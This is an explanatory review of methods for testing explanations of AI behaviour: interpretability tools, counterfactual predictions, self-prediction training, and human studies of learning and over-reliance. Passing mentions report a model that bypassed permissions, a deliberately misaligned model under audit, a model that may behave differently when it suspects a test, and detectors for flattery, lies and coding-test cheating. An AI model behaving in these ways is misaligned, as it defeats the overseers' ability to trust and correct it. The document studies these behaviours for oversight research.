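**Activation oracles** are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, such as "Is the model aware that this is a test?" They are flexible, but *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that their answers were often vague, or invented when pushed to be specific. Many apparent successes came from paraphrasing the nearby text.

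**Natural-language autoencoders** describe an activation without being asked a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two models together. One turns an activation into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. If h is the original activation and ĥ the rebuilt one, training minimizes the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between them. The researchers report the quality of the result as

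fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) ÷ (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0 and perfect rebuilding scores 1. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8. Nothing in the training directly rewards true statements, and the descriptions often include false details. Given a text about Korean historical records, for example, one description named a source that the text never mentions. Broad themes are more reliable, especially when they recur across neighbouring words.

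**Sparse autoencoders** break an activation down into a few features from a large fixed set. Each feature has a short label and is similar to the pregnancy and preeclampsia features that Lindsey and colleagues traced.

### Reading the transcript worked just as well

The predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, received a conversation transcript and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. This is a simulatability test with a tool's output in place of an explanation. The predictor had only the transcript in the comparison condition, but in each of the other conditions it could also use one of the tools up to five times.

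The table shows the results for Gemma, including repeats with two other predictors. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim as more probable than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1.

| Available to the predictor | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
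| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two of them made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. Karvonen and colleagues tried hard to overturn this result, but the tools still didn't help. They allowed between two and ten uses of a tool, varied how much of the text each use covered, and had Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the instructions. They also repeated the test on Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, and on all 4,433 Gemma claims.

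The result also held when Qwen3-8B wrote out its reasoning, though that reasoning could be misleading. When asked to choose two shows from a list of 14, the model picked *Phineas and Ferb* every time and gave the show's popularity as the reason. When the researchers moved the show from first place on the list to last, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

The predictors used the tools, which changed Opus's verdict on 8 to 16 percent of claims, mostly towards "the edit makes no difference". With the natural-language autoencoder, accuracy rose from 74 to 81 percent on false claims but fell from 73 to 63 percent on true ones.

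In one case, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on the video site Twitch, but the user hadn't named a streamer. Gemma filled in "xqc", copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default would have no effect. Without the descriptions, the predictor had correctly identified the default as the source of the name.

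Karvonen and colleagues also checked whether the autoencoder's descriptions stated causes. Among 479 claims where the edit did change the behaviour, the descriptions that the predictor requested stated this explicitly for only three (0.6 percent). Reading the descriptions for every word of the transcript raised the share to 1.2 percent.

That figure doesn't fully explain the failure. We wouldn't expect a description of one activation to include what would happen with a different prompt, but a predictor can still learn from a hint. Hints appeared for 47 percent of true claims and 30 percent of false ones. Adding them to the transcript-only predictions improved the score by only 0.001, so they mostly repeated what the predictor could already read in the transcript.

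### Why the tools did better on planted behaviour

This redundancy is probably the main reason the results differ. The secret word in Taboo stands out because it isn't in the conversation, whereas `max` and `min` are visible in the text.

The two kinds of test are also used for different questions. An auditor looking for a hidden behaviour needs ideas, while a CHIVE claim already supplies one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an agent to find out why a deliberately misaligned version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved as it did. The natural-language autoencoder helped the agent identify the root cause, even without access to the training data, but sparse autoencoders did not.

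Karvonen and colleagues doubt that such tools are needed even to suggest possible causes. They took four behaviours for which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested a cause. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because of faulty training data. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models, which named the published cause within three guesses at least six times out of ten. However, the researchers knew the published causes when they wrote the descriptions, and someone would still have to work out which guess was right.

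A third difference is that the CHIVE test bans interventions. The predictors could read activations but could not change them or edit the prompt, because that would come close to running the experiment whose result they were supposed to predict. The ban is necessary for a fair comparison, but it excludes some of the best ways to find a cause. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description of a model planning to rhyme with "rabbit", replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", and converted the edit back into a change in the model's activations. The model then switched its rhyme about half the time.

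In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) show how much interventions can improve explanations. Their explainer drafts an explanation of why a game-playing model acted as it did, then checks each claim by editing the game state and rerunning the model. Predictions based on the final explanations were right 46 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the best alternative and 18 percent when the explainer only reconsidered its draft. The final test also used edited game states, which may favour this method, but there is no need to forbid such checks outside a test.

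Activations may also contain the needed information without current tools managing to extract it. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) includes a test in which an activation oracle answered questions about what a model was about to say, such as which example it would give. The oracle was right 71 percent of the time, while a strong model that read only the text was right 48 percent of the time. The oracle had trained on similar questions, and the test covered what the model would say rather than why. Still, the result is evidence that activations can reveal something about ordinary behaviour that is hard to get from the text, and it suggests that training the tools on CHIVE's own questions is worth trying.

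Samuel Marks, who supervised the CHIVE project, considers it a fair test of these tools, but not a test of the strongest case for them. In a comment on the forum version, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, he argues that the tools are most promising where prompt edits are hard to design. Suppose a model refrains from harming someone because it suspects it is being tested. To check this, researchers would need to write a scenario that offers a chance to do serious harm but doesn't look like a test, which is very difficult.

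AI companies use explanation tools on behaviour found in ordinary use. Anthropic's system cards contain statements such as "the model viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". Karvonen and colleagues point out that this statement is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the permissions if it had not viewed the bypass as legitimate, which is a claim about cause. They recommend treating such claims as suggestive until an intervention confirms them, and reporting what a reader could have concluded from the transcript alone.

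### Training models to predict their own behaviour

The claims can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues showed a model one of its own conversations, asked whether a particular edit would have changed its behaviour, and trained it to give the measured answer. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims from investigations by Opus, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000 claims from investigations it had carried out on itself. The larger model therefore could not simply have learned from a stronger one.

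Both models improved substantially on new investigations, including some based on staged scenarios instead of real conversations. On every set, their scores were within 0.03 of Opus 4.8's when it read the same transcripts.

The training also carried over to planted cues, which it had not targeted. The researchers asked each model whether removing a cue would change its answer. The accuracies below are calculated from the published error rates, and guessing would score 50 percent.

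| Model | Cue | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | User's opinion on a moral question | 50% | 87% | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B | Suggested answer to an exam question | 50% | 65% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | User's opinion on a moral question | 50% | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Suggested answer to an exam question | 59% | 72% | 80% |

The larger model's accuracy stayed low mainly because it rarely said that a cue had mattered. Varied training data still seems to generalise better than narrow data, since Hase and Potts found that training on cues did not help with general counterfactuals.

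Training the models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. The researchers asked each model why it had acted as it did and trained it to reproduce the agent's written report. Qwen3.5-397B became better at attributing its answer to a cue only when the cue had changed that answer (from 59 to 68 percent accuracy). Qwen3-8B did not improve. After training, it attributed its answer to the user's opinion in 84 percent of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 82 percent of those where it had not.

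Before training, the models' explanations did not help any of five predictors. After training, the explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate, because they were confident, specific and often wrong. Mayne and colleagues' more encouraging results on verdicts about tables may therefore not extend to odd behaviour in open-ended conversations. The training material may also have caused some of the wrong explanations, since the agent's reports can contain errors like the one about `randomNum`.

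### Whether a model has an advantage in predicting itself

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether the trained models had inside information about themselves or had only learned their own habits. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same claims about Qwen, then both on the same claims about Llama. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so the test found no sign of inside information.

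*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*, published in November 2026, reached a different result. It gave Qwen3.6-27B a second role, an "observer" that answers questions about what the model did or would do. Part of the training used claims produced by the CHIVE method. On new tests, such as spotting flattery, lies and cheating on coding tasks, the observer had an average AUROC of 0.907, compared with 0.828 for a strong outside model that read the transcripts. Two larger models with the same training as the observer scored 0.684 and 0.647.

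The paper takes this gap as evidence that sharing the model's weights helps. But the two larger models also did much worse than the outside reader, which had no special training and no access to the weights either. The larger models may have been poor readers, or the training may have suited them badly. Testing them before training as well, and training the outside reader on the same data, would make the comparison more convincing.

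CHIVE's claims probably contributed little to the 0.907 score, because a first stage of training without them already reached 0.904. A second stage added the claims and taught the observer to reason before answering. Its score when it reasoned first rose from 0.719 to 0.823, about the same as the outside reader's. All of these tests used questions with a fixed set of answers, and the paper did not test whether the explanations the observer wrote in its own words were accurate.

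## Measuring what people can do alone after an explanation

A medical student who reads a model's explanation of preeclampsia usually wants to recognize the disease in her own patients, not to predict the model's next answer. To find out whether the explanation helped, researchers test her on some cases, give her the explanation, take the model and its text away, and test her again on new cases. Any improvement that the explanation caused is called knowledge transfer.

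The second test needs new cases because a student who sees the same patient again can repeat the diagnosis from memory. Researchers can make the two tests about equally hard by splitting one pool of cases at random. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves took two tests like these, but without a comparison group.

### What each comparison group rules out

Suppose four groups of students average 50 percent on the first test. They then spend the same time on the same 20 practice cases, with different kinds of help, and take the second test alone. The scores here are invented.

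| Help with the practice cases | Score on new cases |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Correct diagnosis only | 57% |
| Diagnosis and an obstetrician's explanation | 64% |
| Diagnosis and the model's explanation | 65% |

People who read the model's explanations gained 15 points, but practice alone accounts for 3 of these and seeing the correct diagnoses for another 4. The explanations account for the other 8, and explanations written by a person could have produced nearly all of those 8 points.

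The obstetrician's explanation should be about as long as the model's, because readers given three times as much text may learn more just by spending longer on the case. If even a good human explanation doesn't raise scores, the new cases may be too hard for these students, and a poor result for the model would be little evidence that its explanation is bad.

The first test helps keep the groups comparable, as Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In their first experiment, 354 people worked on 12 fraction problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and then on three more without it. The GPT-5 group solved 57 percent of the last three problems, and the control group solved 74 percent. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12, and weak participants with GPT-5 could get three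 right by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 26 percent of the control group and only 3 percent of the GPT-5 group.

In a second experiment, with 667 people, the researchers based exclusions on an unaided test at the start and lost about 12 percent of each group. They also gave the control group a sidebar, so that both groups had something taken away before the final problems. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6 (71 versus 77 percent). If GPT-5 had no effect, a gap that large would arise only about 2 percent of the time.

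### How many people a test needs

Suppose each person answers one new question, and researchers want to distinguish a group that is right 50 percent of the time from one that is right 65 percent of the time. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

people. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it is real (80 percent "power"). The formula gives 167, and a slightly more exact version gives about 170.

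Detecting smaller differences takes far more people. Distinguishing 50 from 57.5 percent takes about 690 people per group. Distinguishing the model's 65 percent from the obstetrician's 64 would take about 36,000 per group, so an experiment of ordinary size can't show which of two good explanations is slightly better.

Asking each person more questions reduces the number of people a study needs, but not proportionally, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. With k questions per person and a correlation of r between a person's answers, researchers can multiply the required number of people by (1 + (k − 1)r) ÷ k. For example, with ten questions per person and a correlation of 0.2, a study that would otherwise need 170 people needs about 48.

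Assigning whole classes to a treatment gives a less precise result than assigning the same number of pupils individually. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial with 1,763 pupils in Sierra Leone, in which researchers randomly assigned 48 classrooms rather than individual pupils. Judging by the width of its confidence interval, the result is about as precise as one from 300 individually assigned pupils.

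### Immediate success, transfer and retention

People may succeed right after an explanation but fail on a new problem, or solve the new problem but forget the method within a week. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) measured immediate success and success on a new problem separately. In five British secondary schools, 165 pupils worked through short maths units online. A pupil who got the first question of a unit wrong received either a prewritten hint or a chat with a tutor. The tutor was either a person or LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, and a person checked each of LearnLM's messages. The pupil then tried the same question again, and later started the next unit, on a new topic.

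| Help | Same question, second attempt | First question of the next unit |
|---|---|---|
| Prewritten hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, checked by a tutor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

Tutoring beat hints by more than 25 points on the repeated question, but by only 4.5 to 10 points on the next topic. A trial that tested only the repeated question would have greatly overstated how well pupils could apply what they learned to a new topic. LearnLM's lead over human tutors on the next topic is uncertain (the 95 percent interval runs from −1.4 to 12.4 points), and it reflects the combined work of the model and its supervisor.

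Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, also measured retention. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay, and let about half of them use AI. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 percent. On an unannounced test a week later, their lead was 3.9 points. A lead that large would arise about 7 percent of the time if AI made no lasting difference, so the evidence that the gain lasts is weaker.

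Researchers also have to make sure that people work alone. In this experiment, students with AI access broke the rules more often on the first test. Excluding students who admitted breaking the rules reduced the immediate effect from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of scores among students), though other corrections reduced it less. Nobody broke the rules a week later.

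A delayed test alone can't show whether people forgot something or never learned it. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 55 students wrote programs with or without AI. Right after the session, 85 percent of those without AI could accurately recall a line of code, compared with 48 percent of those with it. The gap in retention scores was the same 48 hours later, so the AI users had learned less at the start but didn't forget faster.

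What people do between the tests also affects the results. In *Do Gains from Generative AI-Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?*, Akgun and Toker (2026) followed students for seven weeks after an AI-assisted lesson and found that lasting gains depended on how later practice was organized. An experiment on a single explanation should therefore keep later practice the same for every group.

### Planning with a model, then working alone

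*When Models Know More Than They Can Explain* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) introduces KITE, a framework for measuring how well language models transfer knowledge to people. In the experiment, 118 people discussed with a model how to solve a problem, then carried out the solution without it. Their success therefore depended on how much of the plan they had understood.

Models that scored higher on standard benchmarks tended to have more successful users, but the relationship was inconsistent, with some large outliers. Shi and colleagues conclude that passing on knowledge is a separate ability that developers need to work on directly. They also found that success depended partly on behaviour and strategy.

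Even a strong correlation between a model's own skill and how well its users do alone would not show that better problem solvers explain better. A stronger model proposes a workable plan more often, and a workable plan helps even if the model explains it badly. Comparing only the sessions in which the plan was sound would help to separate the effect of the explanation from that of the plan. Exceptions to the correlation are more informative, because a model whose users do worse than its own skill predicts probably has knowledge that its explanations don't convey.

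In this test, people carry out a plan they have just discussed, which is harder than repeating an answer but easier than solving an unfamiliar problem. Adding a related problem they had not discussed would show whether they had learned a method.

### Help that raises scores only while it lasts

In a trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025), 839 Turkish high-school students practised maths with plain GPT-4, with a version that withheld direct answers, or with no AI. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that students with plain GPT-4 did 48 percent better than the no-AI group in practice but 17 percent worse on a later exam without GPT-4. Contractor and Reyes put the exam effect at −0.19 standard deviations for plain GPT-4 and −0.01 for the version that withheld answers. Withholding answers seems to have prevented the harm without producing any extra learning.

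In other trials, the benefit disappeared. Bassner and colleagues (2026) gave German programming students ChatGPT, a purpose-built AI tutor or no AI. Both AI groups did better on the exercise than the control group, but neither learned more. *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (2026) gave two groups of students access at different times to a tutor for mathematical proofs. Homework scores rose for whichever group had access, but exam scores did not.

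Liu and colleagues' experiments suggest that part of the harm may come from people giving up. In the first experiment, the GPT-5 group skipped 20 percent of the final problems and the control group skipped 11 percent, although nobody lost money for a wrong answer. The GPT-5 group solved about 71 percent of the problems they attempted, compared with about 83 percent for the control group, so skipping explains only part of the difference in scores. Researchers should report skipped questions separately, because reduced effort can be mistaken for reduced knowledge.

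In the second experiment, 61 percent of the people with GPT-5 said they had mainly used it to get answers. This group solved 65 percent of the final problems, compared with 76 percent for those who had asked for hints and 77 percent for the control group. The groups had started at about the same level, but Liu and colleagues did not assign people to ask for hints or answers, so asking for answers may not have caused the lower score. Impatient people, for example, may both ask for answers and give up sooner.

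AI help does not generally prevent learning. Contractor and Reyes combined 14 trials in which students took tests alone, and found that those who had AI help scored an average of 0.19 standard deviations higher than those who did not (95 percent interval 0.08 to 0.29). A physics trial by Kestin and colleagues found larger immediate gains from a carefully designed AI tutor than from active-learning classes, but *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) notes that the teaching was too brief to support conclusions about long-term retention.

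The Sierra Leone trial found a gain of 0.26 standard deviations after eight weeks. Teachers set the goals, had pupils work with Gemini in pairs and led a discussion afterwards, while the control classes had their usual lessons. The gain is therefore the effect of the whole lesson format rather than of Gemini's explanations alone. Stronger pupils benefited more. Google estimates a gain of about 0.45 standard deviations for a pupil who started one standard deviation above average, and about 0.06 for a pupil who started one standard deviation below.

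The best evidence that the form of help matters comes from six experiments that Contractor and Reyes review. Each randomly steered learners towards different uses of the same tool, for example by withholding answers or requiring notes. In four of the six, steering people away from having the AI do the work raised later test scores, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. Contractor and Reyes's own experiment fits this pattern. Students who had ChatGPT do the work submitted essays rated 1.5 standard deviations above the control group's, but had no advantage when they wrote alone a week later. That result rests on only about half a dozen students, who chose to use ChatGPT this way.

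A trial of access to a chatbot measures its explanations, its answers and its users' choices together. To test an explanation, researchers should decide what each reader receives. When the readers are already experts, researchers should also check whether they lose skills. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a study in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies before their hospitals introduced it and 22.4 percent after. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed to the drop.

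### Models misjudge what people find hard

Benchmarks for AI tutors also find that being good at a subject differs from being good at teaching it. *MathTutorBench* (2025) reports a trade-off between solving problems and teaching well. In *Is your multimodal large language model a good science tutor?* (2025), models needed problem-solving skill to score well as tutors, but that skill did not guarantee a good score. In *CSTutorBench* (2026), a model specialized in writing code scored 52 percent for teaching programming, while two general-purpose models from the same family scored 78 and 79 percent. Another capable model kept completing the next step for the student, even when told to withhold answers. The paper suggests this habit may come from training models to be helpful. These benchmarks rate the tutor's replies and do not measure what learners can do afterwards.

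The gap may exist because models are poor at predicting which parts of a subject people struggle with. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave exam questions and their correct answers to more than 20 models and asked how hard students would find each question. They compared the estimates with real test results, including those of more than 300 students for each medical question. The rank correlation averaged 0.28 overall and only 0.13 for the medical questions. GPT-5 scored 0.34, below the older GPT-4.1 at 0.44.

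Many questions that are hard for people are easy for the models. For 70 percent of the medical questions in the hardest third, more than nine in ten models answered correctly. Telling a model to act as a weak student made little difference. GPT-5's accuracy on the medical questions fell from 94.6 to 93.9 percent.

An explainer that misjudges difficulty in this way might dwell on easy steps and rush the hard ones, as Tao says AI-written proofs often do. But Li and colleagues did not test explanations, so they haven't shown that models that estimate difficulty better also teach better. They also didn't try giving the models examples of real students' mistakes.

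Another experiment suggests that such information would help. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested explanations that compared the AI's choice with the choice a person was likely to make. These explanations improved people's own decision-making skills more than explanations that only justified the AI's choice. In the British tutoring trial, LearnLM received a description of the misconception behind each wrong answer, so it didn't have to infer what the pupil had misunderstood.

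### Explanation as a search for shared concepts

In the second account, explaining can fail even if an honest, motivated explainer communicates perfectly. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin, 2025) represents the explainer's knowledge as a network of concepts. To explain a new concept, the explainer has to find one that the reader already knows and build a path from it to the new one. In one example, an engineer has to explain a random forest, a program that combines the predictions of many decision trees, to a doctor. Second opinions, which the doctor already knows about, would be a good place to start, but an engineer who begins with the mathematics may run out of time before thinking of them.

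If the explainer knows N_R concepts, shares N_K of them with the reader and tries them in random order, the expected number of attempts is

E(T) = N_R ÷ (N_K + 1).

An explainer who knows 1,000 concepts and shares nine of them with the listener needs 100 attempts on average. With 99 shared concepts, the average falls to ten. An explainer who knows 2,000 concepts but shares the same nine needs 200, so greater expertise can make explaining harder.

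The two may also give up before they find a shared concept, even though one exists. Neither knows how much they have in common, and each failure lowers their estimate. If they start by treating every amount of overlap as equally likely, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is one half at first, about a third after one failure and about a quarter after two. Eventually, another attempt no longer seems worth the effort.

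This is a mathematical argument without an experiment, and its conclusion about expertise assumes that the overlap stays the same, although an expert who knows twice as much may also have twice as much knowledge in common with the reader. Truong and colleagues consider their assumptions favourable to explanation because every concept in the network connects to every other. But the assumption of a random search is unfavourable. In a conversation, a tutor can easily skip most of the list by asking what the reader already knows, which is impossible in a fixed text.

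The two accounts suggest different remedies, which an experiment could compare. Researchers could give a model a list of mistakes that similar readers often make, a list of concepts that the reader knows, or neither, and then have readers of its explanations solve new problems alone. The list of mistakes should help more if models mainly misjudge what is hard, and the list of concepts should help more if they mainly fail to find common ground.

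## Measuring whether explanations help people reject wrong answers

A doctor who uses a model to help with diagnosis has to decide in each case whether to accept its answer. A good explanation should make her more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Accepting a wrong answer is false trust, which many papers call over-reliance and measure as the share of a system's wrong answers that people accept.

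### Why right and wrong answers need separate scores

A test needs both right and wrong answers. Otherwise, an explanation can get a perfect score by making people accept every answer or reject every answer. Researchers should report how often people accepted the right answers and how often they accepted the wrong ones.

Suppose people judge 100 answers from a model, half of them right and half wrong. These numbers are invented.

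| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| Answer and explanation | 90% | 60% | 65% |

The explanations led people to accept 10 more right answers but also 15 more wrong ones, so accuracy fell by five points. Yet the explanations made right and wrong answers hardly any harder to tell apart.

Signal detection theory separates people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones from their readiness to accept answers in general. It assumes that each answer leaves the reader more or less convinced, that the strength of this conviction follows a bell curve, and that right answers are more convincing on average. The reader accepts every answer above some threshold. The distance between the averages for right and wrong answers, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"):

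d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted).

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. A d′ of zero means people can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

Without explanations, d′ is 0.52 − (−0.52), or about 1.05. With explanations, it is 1.28 − 0.25, or about 1.03. The threshold, which is minus the average of the two z values, fell from 0 to −0.77, meaning that people became more willing to accept answers, whether right or wrong.

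How this readiness affects accuracy depends on how often the model is right. With these acceptance rates, explanations raise accuracy whenever the model is right more than 60 percent of the time. If it were right 80 percent of the time, they would raise accuracy from 70 to 80 percent, the same score someone would get by accepting every answer without reading anything. A researcher who reported only accuracy might then conclude that explanations help people spot errors, even though people would accept twice as many wrong answers with explanations as without them.

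Jessica Hullman, writing on Andrew Gelman's blog, objects to calling every accepted wrong answer over-reliance. If a person correctly judges that the AI is more likely to be right than she is, it is sensible for her to accept its answer, even if it turns out to be wrong. Fok and Weld (2023) make the same point in *In Search of Verifiability*, using the example of a person who is right 60 percent of the time and an AI that is right 99.999 percent of the time. This is a good reason not to blame individuals for single decisions. The acceptance rates are still useful for comparing explanations, because the AI is equally reliable in every condition.

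### Experiments in which people mainly accepted more

A real experiment produced a pattern much like the invented one. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable. Participants saw photographs, specifications and a verdict from GPT-5.1, which was right for 75 percent of the listings. Some also saw written explanations, separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, or both.

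People who saw only the overall verdict were right 61.8 percent of the time, and those who saw everything were right 66.9 percent of the time. The group that saw everything accepted more of the right verdicts (77 percent, compared with 68 percent) but also more of the wrong ones (65 percent, compared with 56 percent). These rates give a d′ of 0.31 without the extra information and 0.38 with it. If half of the verdicts had been wrong, both groups would have been right about 56 percent of the time at the same acceptance rates.

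The separate verdicts influenced people only when they agreed with each other. When they agreed, showing these verdicts raised acceptance of wrong overall verdicts from 62.5 to 75 percent. But Mishra and colleagues had chosen the listings so that GPT-5.1 was right equally often whether or not the separate verdicts agreed. Participants may have treated the agreement as independent confirmation, although both verdicts came from the same model.

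More persuasive writing does not necessarily increase acceptance further. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people judge 20 cases each. Half judged whether adults in census data earned more than a certain amount, and the other half judged whether students would pass a course. Participants saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right for roughly 70 percent of cases, either alone or with a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

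The researchers had predicted that more persuasive explanations would increase reliance and reduce accuracy. Instead, only neutral explanations increased reliance by a statistically significant amount compared with showing the prediction alone. Reliance fell with the extreme explanations, perhaps because people found their exaggerated language unconvincing. Accuracy did not differ detectably between conditions. In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions, even though participants learned after every case whether they had been right.

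In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) wanted readers who could follow an explanation but could not solve the problem themselves, so they recruited high-school graduates and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each of the five conditions had 25 people. Each person judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgment. The d′ values below are calculated from the published acceptance rates.

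| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

Palod and colleagues' results don't support their conclusions that chains of thought and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only the two-sided explanations improved people's ability to recognize errors. The chain of thought raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points without raising acceptance of wrong ones, and people who saw it had a slightly higher d′ than those who saw the two-sided explanations. False trust, which the paper defines as the share of *accepted* answers that are wrong, was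 highest when people saw no explanation (47.3 percent).

The experiment is too small to rank the explanations. With about 100 judgments of wrong answers per condition, a difference between two conditions has a standard error of about 7 points. The 4-point rise in acceptance of wrong answers with one-sided explanations and the 7-point fall with two-sided ones could both be due to chance.

Readers were poor judges of how useful the explanations were. In 83 percent of cases, they said the one-sided explanations helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written those explanations afterwards. They said the same of DeepSeek-R1's actual chain of thought in 56.5 percent of cases. When readers found a chain of thought helpful, they accepted 87 percent of the answers and judged 56 percent correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36 percent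 and judged 67 percent correctly.

### Explanations that improved both scores

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, got a much better result with logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They divided 80 university students into four groups of 20. Each student answered ten questions after seeing ChatGPT-5's answers, six of which were right and four wrong.

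| Shown with the answer | Agreement with right answers | Recovery from wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students recovered from a wrong answer if they rejected it and then chose the right one. ChatGPT-5's explanations raised both agreement and recovery. If they had only made students more willing to accept answers, agreement would have risen but recovery would have fallen. Students who saw the explanations were also the only group to score higher than ChatGPT-5, which scored 60 percent.

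However, recovery requires students both to notice that an answer is wrong and to solve the question, and the explanations may have helped with either. The published rates don't show which, and they can't be converted into d′. The paper also reports exactly the same test statistic for recovery and for accuracy, so one of them is probably a copying error. Still, the 20-point rise in recovery is more than two and a half standard errors if each judgment counts as independent.

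The same researchers found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which 100 students had to work out the missing panel in a grid of shapes. The group that saw explanations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 84.2 percent agreement but only 16.2 percent recovery, the lowest of any group. The group that saw probabilities had the highest recovery (37.5 percent). These differences were not statistically significant, and the probabilities came from a different model, which made different mistakes.

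In a smaller experiment, Cohen and colleagues showed 27 students the AI's answer and then its explanation. Accuracy rose from 37 to 50 percent after the answer and was 49 percent after the explanation. Confidence rose only after the explanation. A written explanation may be easier to use on a verbal argument than on a puzzle, where the reader must translate words into shapes. But the two sets of experiments also used different models and explanations, so they don't show why the results differed.

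### Evidence alongside the explanation

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 208 people judge an AI's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites, such as the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. The verdicts came from Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small language model, and half of them were wrong. Everyone could open two documents that the model had used. One group also saw reasons for the verdict, another saw reasons for the model's uncertainty, and the control group saw only the documents, the verdict and a certainty score. Participants chose between using the verdict and doing more research.

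People reported using the documents in 67.8 percent of their decisions and the explanations in 51.8 percent. The explanations made no measurable difference to how well people could tell right verdicts from wrong ones:

| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 0.98 |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 0.98 |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 1.03 |

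People who saw no explanation were much more likely to open all the documents (83 percent, compared with 55 and 57 percent in the other two groups). The explanations may therefore have saved people some reading without making their judgments worse, a benefit that accuracy scores alone would not show.

The experiment can't show how much the documents improved people's judgments, because every participant had them. A cautious person might also choose to do more research to confirm a verdict she believes, so that choice doesn't necessarily mean she rejected the verdict.

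### Whether cheap checking makes the difference

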